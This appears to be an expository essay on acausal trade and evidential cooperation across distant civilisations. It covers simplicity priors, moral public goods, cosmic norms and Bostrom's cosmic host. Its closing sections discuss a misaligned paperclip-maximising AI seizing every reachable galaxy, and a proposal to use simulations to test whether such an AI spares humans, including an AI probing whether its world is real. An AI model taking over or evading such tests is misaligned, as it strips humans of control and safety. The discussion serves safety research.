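How simple the resulting world would be depends largely on how returns diminish. If every goal benefits in proportion to the resources spent on it, the sum is highest when each unit of material goes to whichever product adds the most. A galaxy made of one kind of material might then contain a single product, even if the sum included a million goals. If benefits instead grew with the square root of resources and the goals had equal weight, the same galaxy would contain a million products.

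### What a simplicity prior would do

A simplicity prior gives each utility function a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its description. If one goal takes 100 more bits to specify than another (only about 12 characters of ordinary computer text), its probability is lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With square-root returns, the resources a goal receives are proportional to the square of its weight, so the goal with the longer description would get about 10⁶⁰ times less.

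In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong argues that existing agents have nothing to gain from an agreement based on a universal prior over possible values. Universal priors in computer science usually favour short programs. If agents honoured such an agreement anyway, and its prior also favoured short programs, goals would gain influence just by having short descriptions, whether or not anybody ever held them.

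Long goals could still matter as a group. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many programs with 100 extra bits, which roughly cancels the length penalty on each. Most of these programs would specify unrelated goals, but a large family of very similar long goals could have considerable weight.

Agents that trade only with agents that exist need to know how often each goal occurs. Complicated goals may be common, because evolution favours whatever desires helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, regardless of how long those desires take to describe. Suppose a set of values would take a billion bits to write out, but one inhabited planet in a thousand produces it. Given a program that simulates the laws of physics and samples inhabited planets, it takes only about ten more bits to pick out those values. A prior that favours simple laws, as in Alexander's version of Tegmark's multiverse, could therefore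 give complicated evolved values a high weight.

### Goals that are easy to serve from far away

Another post in Armstrong's series *Acausal trade* examines which utility functions are easy to trade over. The easiest are those that add up across places, like a total utilitarian's, because a distant partner can create more of what the agent wants. Armstrong considers goals about averages almost impossible to trade over, since extra copies of the desired thing may do harm and it may be best for a single agent to do all the work. That claim seems too strong if most of the population is beyond the traders' influence, since Tarsney and Thomas showed that average utilitarianism then becomes almost additive.

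Diminishing returns also make trade harder. Someone who values unique, flourishing humans will value duplicates less, and partners who each create a great many humans are likely to create some duplicates.

Agents can also trade easily if their goals hardly compete. If one wants staples and another wants green objects, both can make green staples. An agent that wants blue objects can make a similar deal with the first agent to make blue staples, but it competes with the agent that wants green objects. Trade is hardest when goals are directly opposed. If one agent wants more green objects and another wants fewer, each may have nothing to offer except to stop pursuing its goal.

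Acausal trade is therefore easier with goals that add up and don't conflict, which favours such goals, but they aren't necessarily short to describe. Armstrong imagines a utility function that counts the nodes in a network where every node knows the name of every other. This is easy to describe but useless for acausal trade, because a second network built elsewhere would not be connected to the first. A detailed vision of a good society may take a long program to specify, but a distant partner who knows the details can build another such society.

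Simple goals do have the advantage of being easier to discover. Gloor expects many agents to know and understand elegant value systems such as utilitarianism, but few to know parochial ones. Armstrong adds that simple preferences are likely to come up often even among agents with different priors. Oesterheld notes that if an agent is very uncertain what would satisfy a value system, that system will have less influence on the agent's decisions, even if it has a high weight.

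A small model shows how large this advantage is. Suppose half of all distant agents want paperclips and the other half want flourishing, a complex value. All of them can make paperclips equally well. But paperclip maximisers understand flourishing poorly, so they produce only half as much utility for it as its supporters would with the same resources. Returns follow the square-root rule.

| Deal | Share paperclip maximisers give to flourishing | Share flourishing agents give to paperclips | Paperclip utility | Flourishing utility |
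|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 20% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 41% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.59 |

With equal weights, the agents that value flourishing do worse than they would alone, so they have no reason to take part. The Nash solution weights flourishing about 1.65 times as heavily as paperclips, and both sides gain. Gloor similarly notes that variance normalisation gives extra weight to value systems that are hard to benefit, so an agent that finds a rare opportunity to help one of them should usually take it. Although simple goals may be easier to serve, the shared objective must still give complex goals enough weight for their supporters to gain.

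### Goods that everyone values a little

Agents with very different goals may still produce similar worlds if they also have some goals in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves ("self-sims"), which nobody else values, or to make "consensium", which everyone values. Each person values their own self-sims a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium.

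If they act separately, everyone makes only self-sims. If they all switch to consensium, each person gives up one galaxy of self-sims and gets a million galaxies of consensium, which makes them all a thousand times better off by their own standards.

People who can observe each other have a reason to cheat, since each would like the others to switch while they themselves keep making self-sims. Evidential cooperation removes this temptation. To decide whether to switch, an agent divides the number of correlated agents who share its consensus values by the number who share its idiosyncratic ones. It should switch if this ratio exceeds the factor by which it prefers its own good, which is a thousand here. Even a dictator who controlled all of Earth's resources might switch. The researchers at Forethought disagree about the size of the ratio because they disagree about how closely decision procedures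 are linked to idiosyncratic values.

The shared utility function could keep a million idiosyncratic terms, including those for self-sims, and still fill every galaxy with consensium. Converting one galaxy to consensium takes 1,000 units of utility from its owner and gives 1 unit to each of a million people, so the total gain is a thousand times the loss.

Combining goals in a single product usually achieves much less. If two agents value their goals linearly and satisfy both almost perfectly in both galaxies, each only doubles its utility. A hundredfold gain would require a product that is nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once, and Forethought doubts that one exists in most cases.

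The thousandfold gain depends on linear values. Suppose instead that each person's utility grows with the square root of their own self-sims and of the total amount of consensium, with self-sims still weighted a thousand times as heavily. The same million people would then put half their resources into consensium, and each would gain only 41 per cent. Forethought also considers people who put a fixed share of their resources into shared causes, however much good those resources do. They wouldn't put more into consensium even if coordination made each contribution yield far more of it.

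The goods that attract the most support need not be the ones with the widest appeal. If a nationalist values the good of the nation a hundred times as much as consensium, they would prefer a deal with a billion compatriots to one with all ten billion people on Earth. Groups might also agree on goods that others consider worthless or harmful, such as leaving vast regions of space untouched or punishing wrongdoers excessively. Consensium itself may also be complex. If it consists of flourishing civilisations, its description could be as long as that of any human ideal.

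### Why the complex terms would remain

Superintelligences that wanted a shorter objective might consider deleting its complex values, but this could remove a large part of the objective. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues from philosophical thought experiments, psychology and neuroscience that human values are complex and difficult to specify. The values of other evolved species may be too.

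Suppose the paperclip maximisers stop counting flourishing but the agents that value it still do. The two groups are then maximising different sums, so by Treutlein's theorem they will usually miss some of the possible gains. If everyone stops counting flourishing, the result could be efficient, just as giving everything to one agent is efficient, but the agents that value flourishing would do better on their own.

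Deleting a value can also waste opportunities to satisfy it without using extra resources. If staples have to be some colour, and green ones take no more resources than grey ones, an objective that ignores colour may not produce green ones. Where returns diminish, even a small share of resources can satisfy much of a value. Under the square-root rule, 1 per cent of a galaxy gives a goal 10 per cent of the utility it would get from the whole galaxy, and reduces the utility of a goal that would otherwise have had the whole galaxy by only half a per cent.

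Even a short objective can require complicated behaviour, because the best action depends on the resources at hand, as a comment on *acausal normalcy* points out. For this reason, Gloor warns against declaring a particular project good for the compromise as a whole. An agent that supports a popular cause may be neglecting a rare chance to help a value system that few others can benefit. If everyone supports popular causes, the same value systems always lose out. He imagines a group called the Complicatedists, whose values gain little from popular causes. If even they devote all their efforts to such causes, they can hardly expect anyone else to look for ways to help Complicatedism.

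The sum might also contain terms humans could not predict. One forum contributor suggests that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, the curves found in nautilus shells, for reasons nobody on Earth knows. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* predicts that the universal law would look mostly alien to humans. But unfamiliar terms need not be complex. A ban on logarithmic spirals would add only a short clause to the objective, though it could change what every participant builds.

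### Replacing a complex value with a simple proxy

The participants could instead agree to replace flourishing with a rough proxy, such as pleasure. Suppose again that half of them want paperclips and half want flourishing, but that bargaining over flourishing and working out how to serve it uses up part of every galaxy. The proxy avoids this, but everyone now pursues it, including the agents that value flourishing. Those agents therefore get only a fraction of the utility that the same resources could have given them.

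If resources are split equally and bargaining has no overhead, using the real value gives each side a utility of 0.71. Without a deal, each gets 0.50. The table shows how high the overhead must be before both sides prefer the proxy.

| Fraction of flourishing that the proxy captures | Flourishing utility with an equal split | Cost at which both prefer the proxy with an equal split | Cost at which both prefer it if flourishing gets a larger share |
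|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.70 | 2% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 19% | 10% |
| 70% | 0.49 | never | 34% |

The agents that value flourishing bear the whole loss from using a proxy, while the paperclip maximisers save the overhead of bargaining. If the proxy captures 90 per cent, both sides can still gain once that overhead exceeds about 10 per cent, provided the flourishing agents receive about 55 per cent of the resources as compensation. If it captures 70 per cent, an equal split leaves the flourishing agents worse off than no deal. Below about 58 per cent, no division of resources makes the proxy better than no deal for both sides.

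A nearly perfect proxy is worth using only if the fraction of the galaxy's resources it saves is at least as large as the fraction of value it misses. Superintelligences might rarely save that much. If calculating the exact objective used up ten stars in a galaxy of a hundred billion, a proxy could save at most one ten-billionth of the galaxy, so one that missed a millionth of the value would lose more than it saved. Agents with fewer resources, such as humans, have more reason to accept rough proxies. But if values are as fragile as Yudkowsky believes, a proxy that looked close might capture almost no value.

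The agents could also keep the real value in the shared objective and each serve it as well as they can. In the earlier model, the paperclip maximisers captured only half the value of flourishing, but both sides gained under the Nash solution because the flourishing agents still served the real value in their own galaxies. If everyone used a proxy that captured half the value, no deal could benefit both sides.

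### Short rules for a long list of values

A superintelligence may be able to handle a single complex value, but it might have to learn about millions of them. Gloor argues that an agent with unlimited computing power would gain the most by including everyone. For other agents, each additional value system takes attention away from serving the rest. He therefore sees no overriding reason to include as many as possible, and suggests that humans mostly cooperate with the value systems they know best. Distant civilisations could do the same with the ones they know.

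Suppose there are 100 equally common value systems, and an agent must use 1 per cent of its galaxy to understand each one it serves. Understanding all 100 would use up the whole galaxy and leave nothing to serve them with. If utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on a value system, the best number to serve is 50. If the agents formed two groups of 50, each agent would spend half its galaxy on understanding the other members and still get five times as much utility as it would alone. Limited computing power could therefore lead to several blocs, each with its own objective.

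But the agents could get the same gain without excluding anyone. Each would choose 50 of the 100 value systems at random and serve only those. If there were enough galaxies, every value system would receive help from about half the galaxies. The rule would be to choose value systems with probabilities that match their weights, study them and serve them. This rule is short, and each agent would do half as much studying as if it studied all 100, although the objective that the rule approximates still includes them all.

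Gloor proposes that humans do something similar by occasionally spending time on rare value systems, each chosen with a probability that depends on how common it is. He warns that this works only if people accept the result when the random choice is an unfamiliar or unpopular cause. If they would quietly choose again, they should expect others to do the same.

General norms like those Critch proposes in *acausal normalcy* might reduce the work further, since agents could derive them without studying particular partners. Gloor's simplest example is that agents should help other value systems when doing so barely sets back their own goals, and avoid harming them for a small gain. Almost any agent could work out and follow this rule, but he thinks it would achieve far less than the largest possible gains from trade.

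## How humans might influence the outcome

No message from Earth will ever reach a superintelligence beyond the cosmic horizon, so humans can't argue or negotiate with it. They could still affect the shared objective in three ways. By taking part in acausal trade, they would add their own values to those the objective combines. Their choices would also be evidence of what similar civilisations choose. Finally, they might help to settle a norm that distant agents reach by the same reasoning.

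### One civilisation among 10²⁰

Suppose 10²⁰ civilisations take part, all with equal resources and equal weight, and no other civilisation shares human values. Human values then make up one part in 10²⁰ of the compromise utility function, but every participant acts on that function. A share of 10⁻²⁰ in each of 10²⁰ regions adds up to one whole region, which is what humans would have controlled without a deal. Oesterheld uses this argument to show that it still matters which values a civilisation gives its AI. A civilisation that gives its AI the wrong values loses at least as much under the deal as it would have lost alone. If the utility produced in each region grows with the square root of the resources used there, it loses far more, because one region's worth of resources spread over 10²⁰ regions produces ten billion times as much utility as the same resources in one region.

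Human choices also have influence as evidence of what other civilisations will choose. If 1 per cent of the 10²⁰ participants reason as humans do, a human choice is correlated with the choices of 10¹⁸ civilisations. Even if the link were weaker, and a human decision to cooperate made each participant only one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the expected number of extra cooperators would also be 10¹⁸. In Oesterheld's more modest example, 99.99 per cent of agents have no connection with the human decision, and the rest become only 1 per cent more likely to cooperate. If the rest number a billion, that still adds 10 million cooperators.

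These civilisations share a way of reasoning but may have different goals. A human choice can therefore be correlated with 1 per cent of all choices without directing 1 per cent of all resources towards human goals.

### Rivals who reason the same way

In a hypothetical case, two causes, art and the relief of suffering, each have half the weight in every civilisation. A campaigner on Earth shifts one percentage point of Earth's weight from art to relieving suffering. If her choice is evidence about what similar campaigners do in 10¹⁸ other civilisations, and half of them prefer art, half of those civilisations move one point towards relieving suffering and the other half move one point towards art. Each cause's total weight stays the same, and all the campaigners have used resources they could have spent on something else.

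Oesterheld compares this to a tug-of-war and concludes that cooperators should not try to pull concern away from one another's values. He makes an exception for a civilisation whose values are far from the participants' average, where it may help if everyone pulls towards that average. How far the campaigns cancel out also depends on how the linked campaigners divide. If 60 per cent of them cared more about suffering, the linked civilisations would move by 0.2 of a point on average, and the whole objective by 0.002 of a point. But groups elsewhere with the opposite leaning would have the same reason to campaign.

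An agent that makes an exception for itself should expect others with equally good reasons to do the same. In one of Hofstadter's games, each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes, but a lone taker gets $43. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis, who would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis's reasons for this policy don't matter to another player, Dana, but she has equally good reasons to exempt herself, so Dennis should expect her to take the $5 if he does.

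Not everyone could become an exception by resolving to do the opposite of everyone else. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A does the same as C.

Humans are in a better position when their choices help other participants. Suppose each linked agent can either produce some utility for itself or produce an amount b for each of k participants picked at random. If all the agents help others, each receives help k times on average and expects k × b. An agent that could produce 10 for itself or 3 for each of five others should therefore help the others and expect 15. This result doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a civilisation has the same reason to help whether it is one of a thousand or one of 10²⁰.

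Finnveden applies similar reasoning to political struggles on Earth. Someone who supports faction A can put resources into a struggle with faction B, or into something both factions want, such as a lower risk of human extinction. Suppose the struggle is worth 1 to A and −1 to B, while the common project is worth g to each. This person's choice is evidence about what supporters of both factions choose on other planets. Let r be the strength of that evidence for B's supporters relative to A's. If the factions are equally common, A's total gain is 1 − r if the person chooses the struggle and g(1 + r) if they choose the project.

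If r is 0, the project is better than the struggle only if g is above 1. If r is 0.1, the lower end of Finnveden's guess about people with different values, g has to exceed 0.82. If r is 0.5, g has to exceed one third, and if r is 1, any common benefit makes the project better. So the argument can weaken the case for promoting one's own values without removing it.

Finnveden doubts that this changes much in practice. The rivalries that may matter most, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, don't seem to him to be mainly about values that extend across the universe. He thinks the idea applies better to people who prioritize the far future. Some of them want to create as much good as possible, while others mainly want to prevent suffering. He suggests that they help each other when it takes little sacrifice, avoid gains that would set the other side back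 a lot, and choose their work more by what they are good at and less by which side they are on.

### An acausal society

Critch thinks discussions of acausal trade focus too much on private bargains between two civilisations. He recommends working out what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value and producing that, because many partners would reward it.

Critch also describes an acausal society, which is more than an economy because its members help decide what the economy values and tolerates. They can agree on norms against harming third parties, and they can refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. He thinks each civilisation has "some kind of vote or influence" over what the society values.

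If humans refused to serve a value system that favours torture, their refusal would have almost no effect unless most other participants independently refused too. If only humans and the 1 per cent of participants who reason alike refused, that value system would lose about 1 per cent of what it gained from the deal. Other participants would be more likely to refuse if the reason for refusing didn't depend on something peculiar to one species.

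Critch expects norms to form in a circle. Agents use what is common as a Schelling point for what to accept as desirable, and what they accept then becomes common. Payor's lemma resolves a similar loop with a short proof, and Critch thinks moral reflection can work the same way. A person considers what would happen if everyone who reflected on a norm and found that it held up then supported it. If that arrangement holds up, the person supports the norm. Critch believes that moral philosophers, and to some extent theologians, have long been doing something like this, though few of them would describe it that way.

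Critch's main candidate for a widespread norm is respect for boundaries. A boundary is anything that roughly separates the causes and effects on one side from those on the other, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch contrasts the rule that visitors need permission to enter a home with a rule that people should copy each season's fashions. Most people find the fashion rule shallower, and he thinks this is because it has nothing to do with a boundary.

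He gives two reasons to expect boundary norms elsewhere. Living things need boundaries to exist and function. Boundaries are also conspicuous, so anyone who thinks about such a norm can easily imagine many others thinking about it too. Applied on a cosmic scale, the norm would require aliens to obtain consent before visiting Earth. It would also require a civilisation to obtain consent before using acausal trade to have somebody else's region filled with copies of its members or artefacts.

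Consent is harder to define when nobody can ask for it, because a distant civilisation would have to predict whether humans would agree, and humans disagree among themselves. Critch urges people to take time deciding whether they want acausal norms to affect their judgment at all. He thinks the norms probably allow this, because nearly everyone would prefer a rule against norms that are impossible to discover in time.

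He doesn't offer any of this as a solution to the danger AI poses to human survival. Norms can be broken, as human behaviour shows, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. He hopes that thinking about norms might make humans somewhat kinder to one another.

### Whether norms are the right model

Dai asked Critch why the result should be a collection of norms instead of a single merged utility function. Critch answered that merging makes an agent vulnerable. The agent has to know whether the others will add utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, or multiply gains, as in the Nash solution. It also has to guard against partners that exaggerate their preferences to get a larger share, and check that no group would do better by merging against the rest. Critch regards the rules for handling these problems as more basic than the utility function they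 produce.

The weighted-sum and norm-based pictures are more compatible than they look. Efficiency doesn't determine how much weight each participant's values get, but norms could. A norm of consent could also follow from the sum itself, if most participants strongly dislike interference in their own regions. One commenter similarly argued that people want strangers to stay out of their houses far more than they want them to dress well, so strength of preference may explain why boundaries matter without a separate principle.

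Another contributor accepted that acausal norms and human morality probably have something in common, because both include rules that benefit everyone who follows them. But human moral philosophy also contains biases that come from human bodies and life on Earth, while norms elsewhere may depend on facts about the universe that nobody here knows. This contributor also thought the claim about boundaries had too little mathematical support. Since people tend to find their own moral convictions obvious, a human guess about a universal norm is weak evidence unless the argument for it would also persuade a very different species.

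Another objection is that even if the norms exist, they may not govern newcomers. Norms describe how members of a settled society treat each other, but a civilisation building its first superintelligence is not yet settled. It could make ruinous choices before it understands the norms. Critch agreed that existing norms are unlikely to control that process.

This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's claim that every sane superintelligence would join the pact. If following the norms benefits an AI, a capable one should discover that. The two views are compatible only if many of the AIs that civilisations might build either have no reason to join or take irreversible actions before considering whether to. An AI might have no reason to join if, for instance, it uses causal decision theory (CDT) or cares only about its own region. Humans may therefore have more influence over whether their AI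 joins than over the pact's terms.

### Fitting in with a cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, focuses less on shaping the norms than on conforming to them. His "cosmic host" is the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation that humans live in, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists, because any one of several hypotheses, such as an infinite universe, would be enough.

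The host could use acausal trade to influence places it cannot reach. Its members could come to share norms by predicting one another, or because advanced societies tend to develop similar values.

Bostrom gives both selfish and moral reasons to respect these norms. One moral reason is consideration for what others want, as when a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment leaves the window open because everyone else has asked for it. Another is humility about ethics. If there are moral facts, he sees no reason why humans, a young species, should be better at finding them than the average member of the host, which surpasses them in almost every other kind of knowledge.

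Bostrom therefore wants any superintelligence that humans build to be a good cosmic citizen that is cooperative, law-abiding and modest. The norms might let it use some of its resources for its own purposes and give it some legitimate influence over what the norms should be. But humans would not get to decide how much. He lists possible voting rules, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of available energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. He thinks it would be wrong to pick the one that seems fairest to humans and insist on it.

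Complete deference could not work for everyone, because if every civilisation built an AI that wanted only to satisfy the others, none would have any goals of its own for the others to satisfy. Bostrom's version avoids this by leaving each citizen some room for its own goals, but Bostrom doesn't say how much. An agent that defers too readily also gives others a chance to make large demands, as in the commitment races described earlier.

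What his advice implies for the present depends on guesses about the host. He suggests that it would probably dislike delays that greatly increase the chance that humans never build superintelligence. He worries more about a global six-month ban, which might become permanent, than about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures, because competitors would catch up and end that pause. If a delay carried little risk of becoming permanent, the host might prefer humans to take the time to make the AI safe. This reasoning assumes that the host would welcome another superintelligence, but it might not welcome a quarrelsome one.

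*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that Bostrom's picture needs better-supported assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens would be rational and inclined to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. A summary of the reply raises the questions of how cosmic norms would form and whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. These doubts also apply to Critch's society. So far humans have only arguments about what such norms require, and they would need some evidence before the norms could guide their choices.

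### What to build into an AI

Humans could affect the outcome most directly through the AI that would take part on their behalf. One of two approaches Oesterheld considers is for designers to write the compromise into the AI's goals, by instructing it to find the cooperators in its model of the multiverse, extract their values and combine them. He thinks this might be about as difficult as extracting human values. But if the theory behind evidential cooperation is wrong, the AI would serve aliens' values and humans would get nothing in return.

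The alternative is to give the AI human values and a decision theory that leads it to cooperate if cooperation makes sense. It could then correct its designers' mistakes about the weights, and stop making sacrifices if it found that nobody else existed. Oesterheld prefers this approach and suggests that research on AI decision theory may be among the most effective things altruists could fund. The experiments on language models described earlier suggest that training can move a model's stated views in either direction, though stated views may not predict what a superintelligence would do.

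Designers could also follow Oesterheld's proposal and give an AI a backup goal that would make it easy to trade with, in case the attempt to give it human values fails. Bostrom similarly thinks that an AI's cooperativeness may matter more to the host than the content of its goals. Cooperativeness depends partly on the AI's decision theory and partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would rather be certain of having one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be indifferent between the two.

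Bostrom infers that the host might want humans to succeed in giving AI their own values if failures tend to produce greedy goals that compete with one another. But if failures nearly always produced the same greedy goal, and most of the host consisted of AIs with that goal, the host might prefer humans to fail.

Finnveden divides the possibilities by whether humans keep control. If they do, he would leave most questions about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) to the future, when people will know more about which values exist and will be deciding what to do with whole galaxies. For now, he would focus on anything that could spoil those decisions, such as hasty commitments.

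Another danger is learning things in the wrong order. An agent that uses evidential decision theory (EDT) can influence only what it has not yet found out. If an AI calculates that most distant civilisations refuse to cooperate, and only then considers whether to cooperate itself, its choice can no longer be evidence that they cooperate. Finnveden notes that no formal decision theory yet avoids all harm from information, and suggests it might be wise to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and humans are more competent.

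If humans lose control of AI, it might still trade with distant civilisations and avoid conflicts with them. Finnveden estimates that ECL could make work on how such an AI would treat aliens roughly 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. He is much less sure about trying to give a misaligned AI goals that other misaligned AIs would like. This idea requires human decisions to be evidence about the decisions of machines with very different minds, and he finds it hard to tell which changes would do more good than harm.

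He still cares whether humans go extinct. Aliens would eventually settle some of the space that humans left empty, but he estimates that they couldn't reach about a third of the space humans could reach first. He would also be surprised if ECL gave humans reason to value the goals of random aliens more than half as much as their own. On those figures, aliens who settled the other two thirds would make up for at most a third of the loss from extinction.

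### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

Several of these proposals postpone the hard questions until humans or their AIs understand more, but waiting can change the answer. Bostrom points out that some selfish reasons to follow cosmic norms may depend on not knowing one's position, as behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. A civilisation that learned its values were common before deciding whether to follow the norms would lose those reasons, unless it had already committed to updatelessness.

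Successors will also start from whatever values humans pass on. Oesterheld thinks many agents, especially undecided ones, want people to reflect more on morality. He is unsure how much insect suffering matters, for example, and would benefit if others studied the question. But many people favour reflection because they expect it to prove them right, and they can't all be correct. Debate may also polarise people further.

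Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against expecting reflection to produce agreement. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they want for its own sake. A life designed for as much pleasure as possible may then look very different from one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. In the same way, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

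Better advice from AI would correct people's factual errors but wouldn't necessarily lead them to the same moral views. If there is an objectively correct morality, it may seem alien to most people, and they may choose not to act on it or even learn about it. If there isn't, people who start with different intuitions and different ideas of how to reflect well have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Forethought concludes that most people probably won't converge on the right view and act on it, even under fairly good conditions.

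Oesterheld suggests the more modest aim of encouraging more people to give some weight to several ethical theories. This would help the deal because the compromise utility function would contain many kinds of concern, whereas people who think hard about ethics often adopt a single theory. Preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences, is an imperfect substitute for the compromise. Like other forms of utilitarianism, it counts agents that don't take part in the deal, and it usually ignores differences in power. Its supporters would also have no particular reason to care which decision theory an AI uses.

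### Bargains among humans

People who can't agree can still trade. In Forethought's main example, most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar society, while a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got all the other galaxies within reach, each group would have a future close to the best it could imagine. Sometimes groups can also share the same resources. For example, if some people value bliss and others value wisdom, they could create beings who have both.

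Trade achieves much less between groups that value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, unless a single product happens to suit them both. Threats could also destroy much of the benefit. Even so, the arguments for trade led William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *What We Owe the Future*, to raise his estimate of how good the future would be if humanity survived. He had put its expected value at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

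Such bargains would affect the values that an AI from Earth brought to any larger deal. Forethought warns that trade among humans may fail if a majority bans things that only a minority values, or if a few people hold all the power, because few moral views would then be represented. Timing also matters, because people may settle for ordinary comforts now but compete for galaxies once they have every comfort.

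Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives people a reason to promote these bargains even between groups whose values they don't share. Oesterheld imagines two such groups on Earth in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the two groups' values are equally common among distant cooperators, an outsider who takes part in ECL should care about the total payoff, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. She should therefore encourage each group to cooperate.

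If one of the groups itself adopts ECL, it has the same reason to cooperate in a single round. Over many rounds, it should sometimes punish defection, because a partner who can count on cooperation has no reason to return it.

Oesterheld also thinks a small group of cooperators should perhaps focus on persuading others to join. On Earth, they can make their coalition easier to find by explaining what they value and how they make decisions. Distant agents will never read that explanation, so humans can become easier for them to predict only by following general norms, such as Gloor's rule about helping when it requires little sacrifice. Rules that depend on one planet's history may suit humans better, but a superintelligence elsewhere would have to know that history before it could count on humans to follow them.

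## Whether the deal would protect humans from an AI with other values

Suppose humans lose control of their first superintelligence, a paperclip maximiser, and it takes over every galaxy it can reach from Earth. If it acts on the compromise utility function, it will give some weight to human-like values, because civilisations elsewhere that hold such values take part in the deal. But this may not keep anyone on Earth alive. Participants who only want as many flourishing lives as possible would be just as satisfied if the machine took the Earth apart and created new people somewhere more convenient. The existing humans would survive only if some participants cared about them in particular, or about creator species in general, and could offer enough in return.

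The humans on Earth would have nothing left to offer, so anything offered in return would have to come from places where a civilisation built an AI that shares its values.

### What survivors elsewhere could pay

If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, humans may keep control of AI in some branches of history and lose it in others. Matolcsi (2024) suggests in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that humans who keep control could give a paperclip maximiser ten planets in their branch in return for it sparing the Earth in its own. If the two outcomes are equally common, the maximiser gives up one planet in its own branch and gains ten in another. Many people would give up ten distant planets from their own share to save eight billion lives, though a total utilitarian would reject the exchange because ten planets could hold more happy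 people than one.

Keeping the Earth habitable could delay the factories the AI needs in order to expand, and that delay may be a bigger loss to the AI than the planet itself. Using an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi calculates that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If aliens are expanding towards Earth, the loss could be as high as one part in 100 million. If eight billion people divided the reachable universe equally, eighty of them would together own enough to compensate the AI for a year's delay, even at the higher figure.

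### Soares's reply

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Nate Soares (So8res) criticised the idea that a paperclip maximiser would have game-theoretic reasons to leave humans a few stars. He attributed this idea to a common misunderstanding that agents who follow logical decision theory, the family that includes UDT and FDT, are friendly to one another.

UDT agents cooperate when another agent's choice depends on their own. Humans can't currently predict an AI's behavior well enough to ensure that they build it only if it will spare them. They are therefore like a player in the prisoner's dilemma who cooperates whatever the other player does. With the payoffs used earlier, a UDT agent gets 2 by cooperating with such a player and 3 by defecting, so it defects.

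A trade with another branch avoids this problem, because the survivors' AI can make what it gives depend on what the paperclip maximiser does. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares gave further reasons for doubt. Survivors might prefer to use their resources for themselves, especially if one large civilisation can create more than twice as much value as two small ones. They might also not know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. There might also be hardly any survivors.

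Survivors may also lose interest once they are safe. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's resolution to spend all his future money on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult would probably honour a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on toys. The commenter answered that this fraction would matter much more to future utilitarians, who could put every extra planet to good use. An updateless survivor would keep the promise anyway, just as it would pay in the counterfactual mugging, but the previous sections gave reasons to doubt that every survivor would be updateless. After the discussion, Matolcsi weakened his promise, saying he would support the scheme, and pay for it if necessary, unless a serious new objection came to light.

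### Paying through simulations

Matolcsi proposes that survivors simulate many societies on the verge of building a superintelligence. The simulations would be good enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over. When such an AI took over its simulated world, the survivors would watch what it did next.

To earn the reward, the AI would have to leave the humans unharmed and prevent anyone from building a rival AI. It would also have to rewrite itself so that it and its successors would let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it did, the survivors would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed the humans or first tried to find out whether its world was real, the survivors would stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

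An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let s be the probability it assigns to being in one. Sparing the humans gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it isn't, so sparing them is better when 10s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above one eleventh. While it is still unsure, the AI has to rewrite itself so that it can't go back on the deal, because it might later become certain that its world is real and that no reward is coming.

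This could work even on an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), since such an agent may cooperate if it thinks it might be a simulation. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over might well reason this way, or might treat the number of simulations as important even if a more consistent agent would not.

For an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across the multiverse, the number of simulations makes no difference. In an example from Soares's comments, survivors control a billionth of all branches and run a trillion simulations, so simulated AIs outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. If the survivors divided all they owned among these simulations, each AI would get a trillionth of a universe. Multiplied by the thousand simulated AIs for each real one, that comes to a billionth of a universe, which is what the survivors could have offered without any simulations. Soares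 at first thought this defeated the plan, but withdrew the objection when another commenter pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for one planet, not a large part of the universe.

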